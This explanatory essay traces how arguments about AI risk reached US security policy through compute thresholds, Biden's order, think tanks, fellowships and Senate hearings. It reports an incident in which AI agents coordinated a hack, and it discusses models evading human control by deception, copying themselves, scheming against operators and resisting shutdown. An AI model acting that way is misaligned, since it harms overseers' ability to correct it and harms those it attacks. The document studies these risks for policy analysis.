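# How AI safety arguments travel from lab researchers into national security policy

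## How to trace an argument about AI risk into security policy

For about a decade, AI researchers have warned governments that advanced systems could do serious harm. Some warnings concern hostile use, in which people or states use a model for cyberattacks or weapons work. Others concern a rival country pulling ahead, or stealing a trained model by copying its weights, the numbers that make up the model and allow anyone who has them to run it. The most contested warnings concern loss of control, meaning AI systems that act outside human direction in ways that people cannot reliably detect, correct or stop. Tracing any of these arguments from a research paper to a presidential order requires care, because much of the process happens in private and the public evidence is easy to overinterpret.

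The researchers work in AI companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and in institutes close to them, such as the Centre for the Governance of AI in Britain. They mainly study frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some measure uplift, the ability a model gives an attacker beyond what other sources already provide. Others work on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, defined the group more broadly to include graduate students, campaigners and NGO staff, and listed their methods as private talks with decision-makers, submissions to government inquiries, open letters, boycotts and strikes.

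The officials work in presidents' and prime ministers' offices, defence ministries, intelligence agencies and legislatures. Some people have been both researchers and officials. Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, told a Senate committee in March 2023 that he had previously worked at the White House National Security Council, served on a national commission on AI and directed the intelligence agencies' advanced research arm (Matheny, 2023).

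A framing is a way of presenting AI risk, including what the danger is, who or what causes it, and what should be done. For example, three people might see the same test result showing that a model is very good at finding flaws in software. One worries that criminals will use it and wants to restrict access. Another expects China to have the same capability soon and wants to build faster. The third worries that the model might use the skill on its own initiative and wants to hold it back until alignment research catches up. Scholars call it securitization when a framing leads people to treat an issue as a security threat that justifies unusual measures.

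A channel is a way a framing reaches officials, such as a commissioned study, a fellowship, a hearing or an advisory board. Another channel is secondment, in which a person works temporarily inside government while another organization employs or pays them.

Uptake is how far an official body then acts on the framing. It comes in four degrees.

- Repeated: officials restate the danger in a speech, a strategy or a preamble. This costs them very little.
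- Defined: officials write down which models, companies or acts count, precisely enough for someone to apply the definition.
- Assigned: a named agency gets the job, usually with a deadline.
- Given money or legal force: a government pays for the work, or someone who refuses to comply breaks the law.

An official body can adopt the premises of an argument to different degrees. In the same document, it might fund work on biological weapons risks but only mention loss of control. Its support for a premise can also weaken over time.

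### What the public record can show

Signed orders, statutes and published rules are the firmest evidence of what officials decided, whom they tasked and by when, but they are poor evidence of motive. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists President Biden's main order on AI as the 59th of 78 items that President Trump revoked on his first day back in office. The preamble covers diversity programmes, borders, climate and inflation, but not AI. The text therefore doesn't show which premises of the AI order Trump rejected, if any.

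Drafts are better evidence of motive, because a change between versions usually means that somebody objected. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order under which companies may voluntarily give the government access to a frontier model up to 30 days before wider release (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). An earlier outline had set the period at 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reported that David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had lobbied Trump not to sign in May. Industry pressure is therefore a reasonable guess, though neither article proves that the lobbying shortened the period. Press accounts are often the only evidence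 of such conversations, and the people who talk to reporters tend to have an interest in how the story is told.

A witness list shows who testified, but not who listened. The U.S. Senate (2023) record of a hearing on advanced technologies, held on 19 September 2023, names three witnesses, all from think tanks. Funding records give an amount, a date and a stated purpose. Staff moves, like Matheny's, show that a person could have carried an idea from one place to another, but not that they did. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* examines the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank with alumni in the Biden administration. The article likewise cautions that officials' ties to the centre did not mean that the centre or its donors dictated their opinions.

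Similar wording doesn't show which text influenced the other, though it is the most tempting kind of evidence. In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Senator Ted Cruz argued that RAND, which had helped with the drafting, had an outsized role in Biden's AI order. Alongside grants, shared personnel and a Politico report, he cited a textual match, saying that the order contained all six recommendations Alstott (2023) had made to the Senate that September in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*. Cruz was a hostile reader, but even if the match is as close as he thought, the influence could have run in either direction. Biden signed the order six weeks after the testimony. The drafters may have borrowed from the testimony, or the draft may already have been far along and a witness who knew its contents recommended what was in it.

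Two texts can also share a phrase because both draw on an older text, or because people in the field have begun to talk the same way. A shared phrase is stronger evidence that one text drew on the other when the phrase is unusual, when the earlier text has a firm date, and when a draft or a named participant connects the two.

Much of the remaining evidence is classified. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) notes that Trump's national security memorandum of June 2026 provides for a classified annex, and the order he signed three days earlier also has a classified component, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Outsiders therefore cannot see which threat assessments officials read, what government testers found, or what instructions intelligence agencies received. An argument's appearance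 in a public text is good evidence of at least some uptake, but its absence is only weak evidence that officials rejected it. If a public memorandum doesn't mention loss of control, for example, officials may have dismissed the risk or dealt with it in a classified annex.

### From a footnote to a federal reporting duty

One US rule required companies to tell the government about any training run that used more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. It went through all four degrees in just over a year.

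*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., July 2023) argues for reporting requirements from three premises: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, during training or after release; safeguards on a released model can fail; and models spread through open release, imitation or theft. If all three are true, a regulator who waits for harm will act too late, so regulators need to know about a model while the company is still building it. The paper's 24 authors include staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

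Nobody can test a model before it exists, but a developer knows in advance roughly how much computation a training run will take, and more computation tends to produce more capable models. To identify which models to cover, the paper therefore suggested, in a footnote and again in an appendix, an example threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication). A computing cluster running at a theoretical maximum of 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second would need 10<sup>26</sup> ÷ 10<sup>20</sup> = 10<sup>6</sup> seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach it. The paper estimated that this much computation would cost around $100 million or more.

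They wrote that they had no definite recommendation, but suggested that the threshold might fall over time. As algorithms improve, the same amount of computation produces more capability, so a fixed threshold lets through steadily more dangerous models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) has the threshold rising instead, so that it catches only a few systems at the frontier. The disagreement is over whether the threshold should track danger or keep the burden on a handful of rich companies. Yacine Jernite of the AI company Hugging Face said in KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous* that the measure had emerged in good faith but was already growing obsolete, because developers were doing more with smaller models.

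Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, repeats the danger in its definition of "dual-use foundation models" (Federal Register, 2023). These are large, broadly useful models that perform well, or could easily be made to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. The order gives three examples of such tasks, all of which have counterparts in the July paper: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control. The paper describes the third as "evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation", and the order describes it as "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The order's definition omits the paper's fourth example, tailored disinformation. The order sets the reporting threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or 10<sup>23</sup>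 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, until the Secretary of Commerce sets better thresholds.

Even without a citation, a common origin seems very likely, because the two texts share an odd phrase and the same number, and the paper came out more than three months earlier. It is harder to tell who carried the words into the White House, since the paper had many well-connected authors and reviewers, and the idea of regulating by computation was already in circulation. Anderljung and colleagues quote Matheny calling for a licensing regime that would cover the computation used to build models. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, various scholars, AI labs, and governments around the world have supported such thresholds.

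Biden's order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies. They had to disclose their training plans, who held the model weights, how those weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. The order relied for its legal force on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline.

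In September the bureau proposed a permanent version in the Federal Register (2024). Any company that had conducted such a training run, or planned one within six months, would notify the bureau every quarter and then answer its questions within 30 days. The bureau promised to keep the answers confidential. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies crossed the thresholds for models and computing clusters. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) observed that no known model had crossed the model threshold when it was written. That fits the original argument, which was about the next generation of models, but it also means that agreeing to the rule imposed little burden.

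The reasoning changed as the argument moved into policy. Anderljung and colleagues had argued from public safety, but the Defense Production Act is about whether American industry can supply the country's defence. So the bureau argued that the military's suppliers would need these models to stay competitive. It said the government therefore had to know how many companies were building them and whether the products were reliable and secure against attack. The bureau put misuse by adversaries last, and the risk that a model might copy itself appears only as one item in a list of test results. A reader who searched only for the number 10<sup>26</sup> would miss these changes and conclude that the bureau had adopted the researchers' argument unchanged.

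The Federation of American Scientists judged in *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* that the bureau had neither the mandate nor the resources to coordinate a response to what companies told it. The permanent rule was also still a proposal in AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a public tracker of AI laws based on a copy collected in mid-November. On 20 January 2025 Trump revoked the order behind the rule. Companies had been legally bound only by one compulsory survey and a reporting duty that lasted less than fifteen months.

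The threshold outlasted the order. In July 2025, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* described 10<sup>26</sup> as the standard that had emerged for extra scrutiny. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that the European Union had set a threshold ten times lower, at 10<sup>25</sup>, and attached heavier duties to it.

### Dates

Secondary accounts do not always agree on dates. For instance, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) dates Trump's national security memorandum to 6 June 2026, though Trump signed it on 5 June.

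| Date | Document or event |
|---|---|
| January 2017 | Asilomar conference in California; several thousand AI researchers later sign its principles |
| July 2017 | China's State Council issues its national AI development plan |
| March 2021 | The US National Security Commission on AI delivers its final report |
| July 2023 | *Frontier AI Regulation* proposes reporting duties for frontier models |
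| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Britain hosts the first global AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park |
| August 2024 | The EU's AI Act enters into force |
| October 2024 | Biden issues National Security Memorandum 25, on AI |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 |
| February 2025 | Britain renames its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute |
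| July 2025 | The White House publishes America's AI Action Plan |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs Executive Order 14409, on voluntary early access to frontier models |
| 5 June 2026 | Trump signs National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, replacing Memorandum 25 |
| 12 June 2026 | The Commerce Department puts Anthropic's most advanced models under export controls |

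## Think tanks, fellowships and staff on loan

Nobody has shown publicly who brought the wording of *Frontier AI Regulation* into Biden's order. People outside government have four main ways to get an idea into a draft. An agency can commission a study from them, a charity can pay for them to work in an official's office as fellows, their employer can lend them to an agency, or the agency can hire them. A different person can keep an idea out in each case, although reporters and senators often treat all four as a single network.

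| Channel | Who asks | Who pays | Who supervises | How an idea gets into a draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioned study | An agency with a question to settle | The agency, by contract | The contractor runs the work and officials review it | Officials adapt a recommendation after delivery |
| Outside-funded fellowship | A charity selects fellows and a host office takes one | The charity and its donors | Senior staff in the host office | The fellow briefs the boss or helps to write a bill |
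| Secondment | An agency that wants a particular expert | The home institution, the agency or both | Agency managers | The expert writes policy as a working official |
| Permanent hire | An agency with a vacancy | The agency | Agency managers | The employee writes policy, with no employer to go back to |

Researchers who write a commissioned study have no say over it once the agency has it. A fellow may be in the room while staff write a bill, but usually in a junior role. A seconded expert can hold real authority. A study is also easier to trace than a fellow's suggestion in a meeting, because the study has a date and a title page and the suggestion usually goes unrecorded.

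### Which law covers which placement

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets organizations such as universities and nonprofits lend staff to federal agencies. In July 2024 Senator Cruz opened an inquiry into its use for AI staff. He complained in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin* that agencies don't have to report these loans to the government's central personnel office and that they get the staff at no cost.

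The second complaint doesn't fit the best-documented AI case. While Jason Matheny, now the head of RAND, worked in the Biden White House, he brought in Ben Buchanan from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Georgetown think tank Matheny had founded. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed the university every month, according to documents the Washington Examiner obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. The money therefore came from taxpayers. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff, and that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

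The 1970 Act probably doesn't cover most of the fellows whom nonprofits pay to work on Capitol Hill. Bordelon (2023), in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, wrote that it does, and the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* repeats the claim. The Act's definition of a federal agency includes a few legislative bodies, such as the Library of Congress, but it doesn't name senators' offices or congressional committees. The House and Senate have their own ethics rules for people who work there on outside money. Two fellows paid by the same organization can therefore be under different conflict-of-interest rules if one works at the Defense Department and the other in a Senate office.

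### Two studies that agencies asked for

In 2017 Harvard's Belfer Center published *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, which Greg Allen and Taniel Chan had written for IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm. Matheny was IARPA's director at the time. Allen and Chan compared AI with earlier military technologies, including nuclear weapons and aircraft, and gave policymakers three goals: keep America's technological lead, support peaceful and commercial uses, and reduce catastrophic risk. IARPA funds research and doesn't write rules, so other agencies would have had to act on the recommendations.

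The State Department's study began with Gladstone AI, a four-person company that was looking for a customer. Edouard and Jeremie Harris, the brothers who run it, had briefed officials on AI risk since 2021. By their account in Time's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, officials tended to agree that the risks were significant but say that another department was responsible. In late 2021 the brothers found the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which deals with chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. Jeremie Harris and Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official who was then Gladstone's chief executive, briefed the bureau. In October 2022 it invited bids for a report to help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors, and Gladstone won the $250,000 contract.

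The people who answered the bureau's question had therefore helped to prompt it. This was not improper, but it makes the phrase "government-commissioned" rather weak evidence that officials had developed the concern on their own.

Gladstone spent thirteen months on the work, spoke to more than 200 people in governments, AI companies and safety groups, and delivered 247 pages on 26 February 2024. Harris, Harris and Beall (2024), in *Defense in Depth*, reasoned roughly as follows:

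- The leading labs openly intend or expect to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at all economically and strategically important work, by about the end of the decade.
- Competition pushes them to spend on capability at the expense of safety and security.
- With poor security, a rival could steal a model and use it against the United States.
- The labs themselves take seriously the possibility that they could lose control of what they build.
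- As these capabilities spread, both dangers grow, and ordinary policymaking is too slow to keep up.

For the premise about control, the summary cites OpenAI's July 2023 announcement of an alignment programme and Anthropic's September 2023 policy on scaling up its models. This documented path from the labs' own words to a text written for a security bureau is unusually short. The premise therefore rests, at that point in the summary, on what the labs believed about their own systems.

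The plan starts with emergency safeguards and export controls. Congress would then establish civil and criminal liability and create a regulator with the power to license AI development. Treaties would later extend the system abroad. The harshest proposals appear in Time's account of the full text. Training a model with more than a set amount of computation would be illegal, with one example limit just above what GPT-4 had needed. Developers would need permission above a lower threshold, and the government would urgently consider banning the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with prison for offenders.

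To set such limits, Harris and colleagues proposed the "breakout timeline", the time someone starting from scratch would need to train a system equal to the current best. Their example rules aimed to keep that time at 18 months for a model like GPT-4, under worst-case assumptions. Arms-control officials already used "breakout" for the time a country would need to produce enough material for a bomb, so the term would have been familiar to a nonproliferation bureau.

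Some of the evidence was weak. Gladstone asked experts at the labs for the chance that an AI incident would have "global and irreversible effects" during 2024. Their answers ranged from 4% to 20%, according to Egan's *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*, and Gladstone warned that these estimates were informal and probably biased. No such incident occurred that year, which is consistent with the estimates.

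A State Department official confirmed to Egan that the department had commissioned the report and stressed that it did not represent the government's views. A White House spokesperson pointed to Biden's existing order. Greg Allen, by then at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told Time that the government was extremely unlikely to adopt the ban on large training runs, and it has not done so. The department didn't reply when Time asked whether it had added AI to its list of monitored risks.

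The bureau, under a new name, later funded one part of the problem. In 2026 it offered $4 million for projects on the misuse of AI models in chemistry and biology, through the State Department's *Mitigating Proliferation Risks Posed by Artificial Intelligence Enabled Molecular Models*. An earlier call from the same office, under the bureau's old name, had covered AI models for designing chemicals. To explain the need for the work, the 2026 notice cites journal articles showing that models for finding new medicines can also find potential weapons. That explanation doesn't mention Gladstone, and none of the notice's listed objectives concerns loss of control. The bureau funded work on the danger closest to its existing job, and may well have done so without Gladstone.

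### How CNAS made catastrophe easier to accept

Gladstone's report defined catastrophic risks as those "up to and including events that would lead to human extinction". Three months after it came out, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank close to the defence establishment, asked people to stop using "catastrophic" that way. Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers wrote CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024) for security professionals who, they thought, were hearing about biased algorithms from some people and human extinction from others, and missing the dangers in between.

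One ranking of crises is based on who can cope with them. Local authorities can handle an emergency, and regional authorities can handle a disaster. A catastrophe requires the highest level of state response, and the state at first fails to manage it, with large losses of life or economic damage. An existential event overwhelms every state and ends in human extinction or the irreversible collapse of civilisation.

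The argument is that the AI abilities that could cause a catastrophe are closer than those that could end humanity, so the case for worrying about them is less speculative. Many AI catastrophes would also be versions of threats the government already prioritizes, such as a biological attack, a financial meltdown or nuclear escalation. An official can therefore act on catastrophic risk without taking a position on extinction.

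Drexel and Withers kept much of the researchers' technical case but made larger changes to the cause and the remedy. Their list of technical safety problems includes alignment and loss of control, along with more ordinary faults such as poor calibration, where a system is more or less confident than it should be. They judged that an AI catastrophe was especially likely to start in China, because the Communist Party is rushing development, censors news of accidents and has handled past crises badly. They recommended better testing, more study of AI in high-risk fields, international safeguards and plans for accidents abroad. They did not recommend licences or a cap on computation, and they warned officials against fixating on worst cases to the detriment of a technology America needs.

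This translation is skilful, but it loses part of the researchers' argument about control. The scale sorts events by how bad they get, whereas that argument is about how they start. A model that evades its operators might cause either a catastrophe or something worse, and nobody may know which at the time. National resilience is a sensible answer to a crisis the state can recover from, but it does little against one that removes the state's ability to respond. An official who accepts the CNAS version has good reason to prepare for AI-assisted bioterrorism but less reason to fund alignment research.

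Part of the case is also out of date. In 2024, Drexel and Withers wrote that current systems did not yet noticeably change catastrophic risk in any one field. By autumn 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* cited an incident in which hundreds of OpenAI agents coordinated a hack of the AI company Hugging Face.

### CSET, RAND and the executive order

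Much of the money for think-tank work on AI risk came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that is financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and that became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Government agencies did not commission most of this work. The foundation is close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out by evidence and reasoning how to do the most good. Many effective altruists rank an AI catastrophe among the world's most important problems.

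In January 2019, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $55 million over five years to launch CSET under Matheny, and filed it under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank* (Muehlhauser 2019) described the centre's purpose more broadly, as policy analysis on security and emerging technology. Open Philanthropy added $42 million in 2021. CSET said the enlarged grant took its funding past $100 million and reflected its main funder's confidence in its work and its "policy outcomes". A CSET spokesperson told Bordelon that the centre had complete discretion over its research and recommendations.

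People in government read CSET's reports, but the reports' influence is harder to trace than the later careers of its staff. Matheny and Buchanan went to work at the White House. Two other former employees later held senior posts at the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places fellows in government, and one of them co-founded the institute.

Matheny moved to RAND in 2022. The next spring Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million for work on advanced AI and $10 million for biosecurity, all for Matheny to spend at his discretion. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who had worked with Matheny in the White House, emailed a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI to members of another philanthropic network. According to Bordelon, Alstott wrote that about 40 congressional staff from both parties had already seen it, that it was "not a RAND report", and that recipients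 should keep it off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email and said the document wasn't final.

This is in effect a fifth route. Alstott, a think-tank researcher with good contacts, sent a draft to people who might use it. No agency had commissioned the text, and Alstott was not on loan to anyone.

RAND seems to have contributed to Biden's order in a similar way. Days before Biden signed it, Matheny told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had informed "a key executive action expected from the White House next week", the Washington Examiner reported. A RAND spokesperson later said it had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. But according to a Politico report that Cruz relayed in his letter to RAND, in the Senate Commerce Committee file, Alstott and others had supplied "substantial" written drafts, especially for Section 4, which contains the reporting duties.

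Sella Nevo, who directed a small RAND centre and had co-written its study on protecting model weights, told VentureBeat in December 2023 that the centre had not known about the order or been directly involved. Nevo said the rules on securing weights came from voluntary commitments companies had made to the White House months earlier. Nevo was speaking for one centre and Alstott worked in another, so both accounts could be true.

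RAND's own statements establish that it helped with Biden's order, but how much it wrote is uncertain without the drafts. Alstott proposed licences in April, and Matheny had also recommended licensing to Congress. The order instead required companies to report what they were doing and let them continue. This suggests that if RAND staff supplied much of Section 4, they worked within limits that other people had set.

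### Fellows

Horizon began in 2022 with about $3 million from Open Philanthropy. Good Ventures, another charity of Moskovitz and Tuna, gave it $11.8 million in 2023. By October 2023 Bordelon had counted more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The Washington Examiner later counted nine fellows that Horizon had placed in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, as well as others in the Defense and Commerce Departments and the White House.

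Reporters asked several hosts what their fellows did. The answers range from specific to nothing at all.

| Host | Fellow's field | What the host told reporters |
|---|---|---|
| Sen. Martin Heinrich (Democrat) | AI | The fellow always works under senior aides, and the senator decides policy |
| Sen. Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | AI; came directly from OpenAI | Would not say whether the fellow worked on the senator's licensing plan |
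| Sen. Todd Young (Republican) | Biosecurity | The fellow has limited involvement in AI policy |
| Sen. Mike Rounds (Republican) | AI | No response |
| Sen. Jim Banks (Republican) | Not stated | No response on whether the fellow shaped a bill on chip exports |
| House Science Committee | AI | The fellow works on the committee's priorities, under its policy staff |
| Senate Commerce Committee | AI | The fellow worked mainly on the CHIPS and Science Act, and the committee then hired them |

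Heinrich, Rounds and Young were the three senators closest to Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's work on AI legislation. Photographs from Schumer's closed AI forum in September 2023 show at least two Horizon fellows, from the offices of Heinrich and Rounds.

Horizon's profiles give more detail. According to one, a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee worked on "supporting export controls". Another fellow worked at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which ran the reporting survey under Biden's order, and studied whether export controls could reduce combined AI and biological risks. Both received offers to stay in government, so a charity's grant can lead to a permanent public job.

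Some policy fellows work outside government. More than 3,700 people applied to the Federation of American Scientists' policy fellowship in 2026, and those selected for the AI safety group write proposals at the Federation. One proposal concerns Trump's June 2026 order on early access to frontier models. Its objection is that the director of the National Security Agency both helps to set the classified test and decides which models meet it. Under the proposal, defence-sponsored research centres would check the models instead and report to the agency, at a first-year cost of roughly $30–75 million. Because the proposal is public and dated, any later borrowing from it will be easier to spot than borrowing from advice given inside a Senate office.

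### Moves between labs and government

The US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department set up after the Bletchley summit, made the best-known hire from the research side when it named Paul Christiano its head of AI safety in April 2024. Christiano had helped develop the argument about loss of control. He had led alignment work on language models at OpenAI and then founded a nonprofit that tested models for dangerous abilities. His new job included designing and overseeing tests of frontier models for capabilities that matter to national security, but the institute had no power to block a release. Britain recruited from the labs on a larger scale.

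People also move from government to the labs. Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board in June 2024. Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on technology at Biden's National Security Council, later went to Anthropic to run its national security policy. The Daily Beast's *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump* presented such hires as partisan. But most of Biden's senior AI staff went to universities and think tanks instead, according to Pirate Wires.

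People who move between labs and government can carry ideas in either direction. A former security official may teach a lab to describe its worries in terms of theft and sabotage, because the official's former colleagues respond to those terms. The lab also gains someone who knows which government office to contact.

For a short time, Matheny both ran RAND and sat on the trust that elects some of Anthropic's directors. RAND said that it had reviewed the trust post for conflicts and that Matheny had no financial stake. VentureBeat reported that his term ended on 31 December 2023, though Cruz's letter nine months later still listed him as a member.

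### The charge that Open Philanthropy bought influence

Critics on the left and the right have accused Open Philanthropy of paying to put one view of AI risk at the centre of US policy. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Bordelon that a focus on extinction would steer lawmakers away from harms AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, added that Congress has a short attention span for technology and might act only once. Cruz, who is much less concerned about algorithmic bias, argued that the loaned staff were serving large AI companies and linked this to a wider complaint about censorship.

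Both sides cited financial ties. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021, and Luke Muehlhauser, the foundation's AI policy officer, sat on Anthropic's board. Raji said that if Washington required licences, only a few companies could comply, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

Mike Levine, the foundation's spokesperson, replied that the OpenAI grant was for safety work and bought no shares, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. He also said that rules for frontier models would burden the richest companies but not smaller ones. Moskovitz promised to give away any profit from Anthropic, and in 2025 he moved his stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity.

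The claim that all this was about profit is the weakest part of the charge. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, publicly opposed licensing in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners". That same year, Alstott and Matheny at RAND, which the foundation was funding, were promoting licensing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also favoured it, so the companies with ties to Moskovitz disagreed with each other.

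The claim about ideas is harder to dismiss. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said the programme had no policy goals, didn't screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk and didn't direct fellows to particular offices. Levine said the foundation had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows. But an Open Philanthropy document last updated in August 2022 said the fellowship would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests ...". The same document said the fellowship valued ideological diversity and required no particular worldview. The sentence about shared interests no longer appears on Horizon's page. The Washington Examiner reported that some fellows have since published essays against the apocalyptic arguments and against heavy regulation.

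A funder can have influence without giving orders. If it pays for thirty knowledgeable people and most of them already worry about catastrophe, offices short of technical staff will hear that worry more often. The assurances from Horizon and the host offices cover only instructions and supervision, so even if entirely true, they don't answer this version of the charge. Nevo came closer to answering it in a reply to VentureBeat, saying that until recently effective altruists were among the main groups working on AI safety at all, so there was a decent chance that anyone with long experience in the field had dealt with them in some way. On this account, the ties partly show who had studied the subject, and a government that avoided such people would have had fewer experts to ask.

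Outside funding of government staff extends to other donors and other views of risk. Winters (2022) described in *Playing Both Sides* how Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had indirectly paid staff in Biden's science office through his philanthropy. Cruz complained in a press release that this office was trying to combat algorithmic discrimination, the sort of present-day harm Raji wanted Congress to address. TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science also pay for fellows on Capitol Hill.

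### What would show that a fellow changed a text

The best proof would be two dated versions of a bill, one from before the fellow worked on it and one from after, with an email or tracked changes linking the new words to the fellow. A colleague's account on the record would be nearly as good. An unusual phrase from the fellow's earlier writing would also help, as "deception and obfuscation" helps connect Biden's order to *Frontier AI Regulation*. Even then, the senator might have wanted the same thing without the fellow. One way to check would be to compare the senator's bills from before and after the fellow arrived, or to compare them with those of similar members who had no fellow.

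Published accounts of Horizon contain none of this. They show that fellows attended meetings and worked on relevant subjects. An Open Philanthropy web page also said that fellows would be "drafting legislation", but it didn't identify specific wording in any bill. More evidence may never appear, because the Freedom of Information Act, which produced the papers on Buchanan's secondment, doesn't apply to Congress.

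Banks's office is the most suggestive case. While it had a Horizon fellow, it worked with Senator Elizabeth Warren's office on letters about the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings with China. In August 2025 Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips, and the Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill. The timing is equally consistent with the fellow bringing the idea to Banks and with Banks, who had already served on the House's select committee on China, taking on a fellow to help with a bill he wanted.

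## Testimony, advisory boards and official commissions

Formal advice usually reaches the public record, because legislators publish testimony and most advisory bodies publish reports.

| Channel | Who chooses the speakers or members | Is the advice public? | Must anyone answer it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing | The committee's chair, usually with the senior member of the other party | Yes | No |
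| Standing advisory board | The president, a cabinet secretary or congressional leaders | Mostly, apart from classified work | Rarely |
| Commission or task force with a mandate and a deadline | Whoever the founding law or order names | Usually the final report, though officials often meet in private | Only if the founding law or order requires it |

Much of this openness comes from the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, which generally requires federal boards with outside members to hold open meetings, release their papers and have a balanced membership. The Act doesn't cover groups made up entirely of federal officials, so a task force of cabinet members can meet in private.

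### From a Senate hearing to a bill

On 25 July 2023 the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on technology, led by Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, heard three witnesses. All three had signed a public statement that AI posed a risk of human extinction, so the senators heard from no one who was sceptical of that risk.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, focused on biological weapons. Anthropic and biosecurity specialists had spent six months studying which steps in making a weapon depend on knowledge that is hard to find online or in textbooks. Amodei said models could already fill in some of those steps, though unreliably, and might fill in all of them within two or three years. He wanted powerful new models to pass safety tests before release, including tests by outsiders and government security experts.

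Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist whose work underlies much of modern AI, warned that AI as capable as people might be only years or a couple of decades away. He asked for public research into defences against systems that escape control. Stuart Russell of Berkeley proposed a kill switch that operators would have to use if a system broke into other computers or copied itself. He also wanted the government to force companies to withdraw systems that broke the rules.

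About six weeks later Blumenthal and Hawley published a short framework for a law, under which an independent body would license companies that build advanced models. Bengio joined the advisory board of Britain's AI taskforce that same September. The framework didn't become law, but Amodei's request for testing before release reappeared two years later in a bill from the same two senators, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025. It would work as follows:

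- The bill covers AI systems trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.
- The Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, would set up a testing programme, with classified tests where necessary.
- Developers would have to take part and hand over information on request, including model weights.
- Anyone who released a covered system without complying would owe at least $1 million a day.
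- Within about a year, the department would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight.

The tests would look for loss of control, among other dangers. The bill's definition of loss of control includes systems that exceed their assigned scope or resist oversight and shutdown. It also defines "scheming", in which a system deceives the people who run it. These definitions are much closer to the researchers' argument than anything in the Commerce Department's reporting rule.

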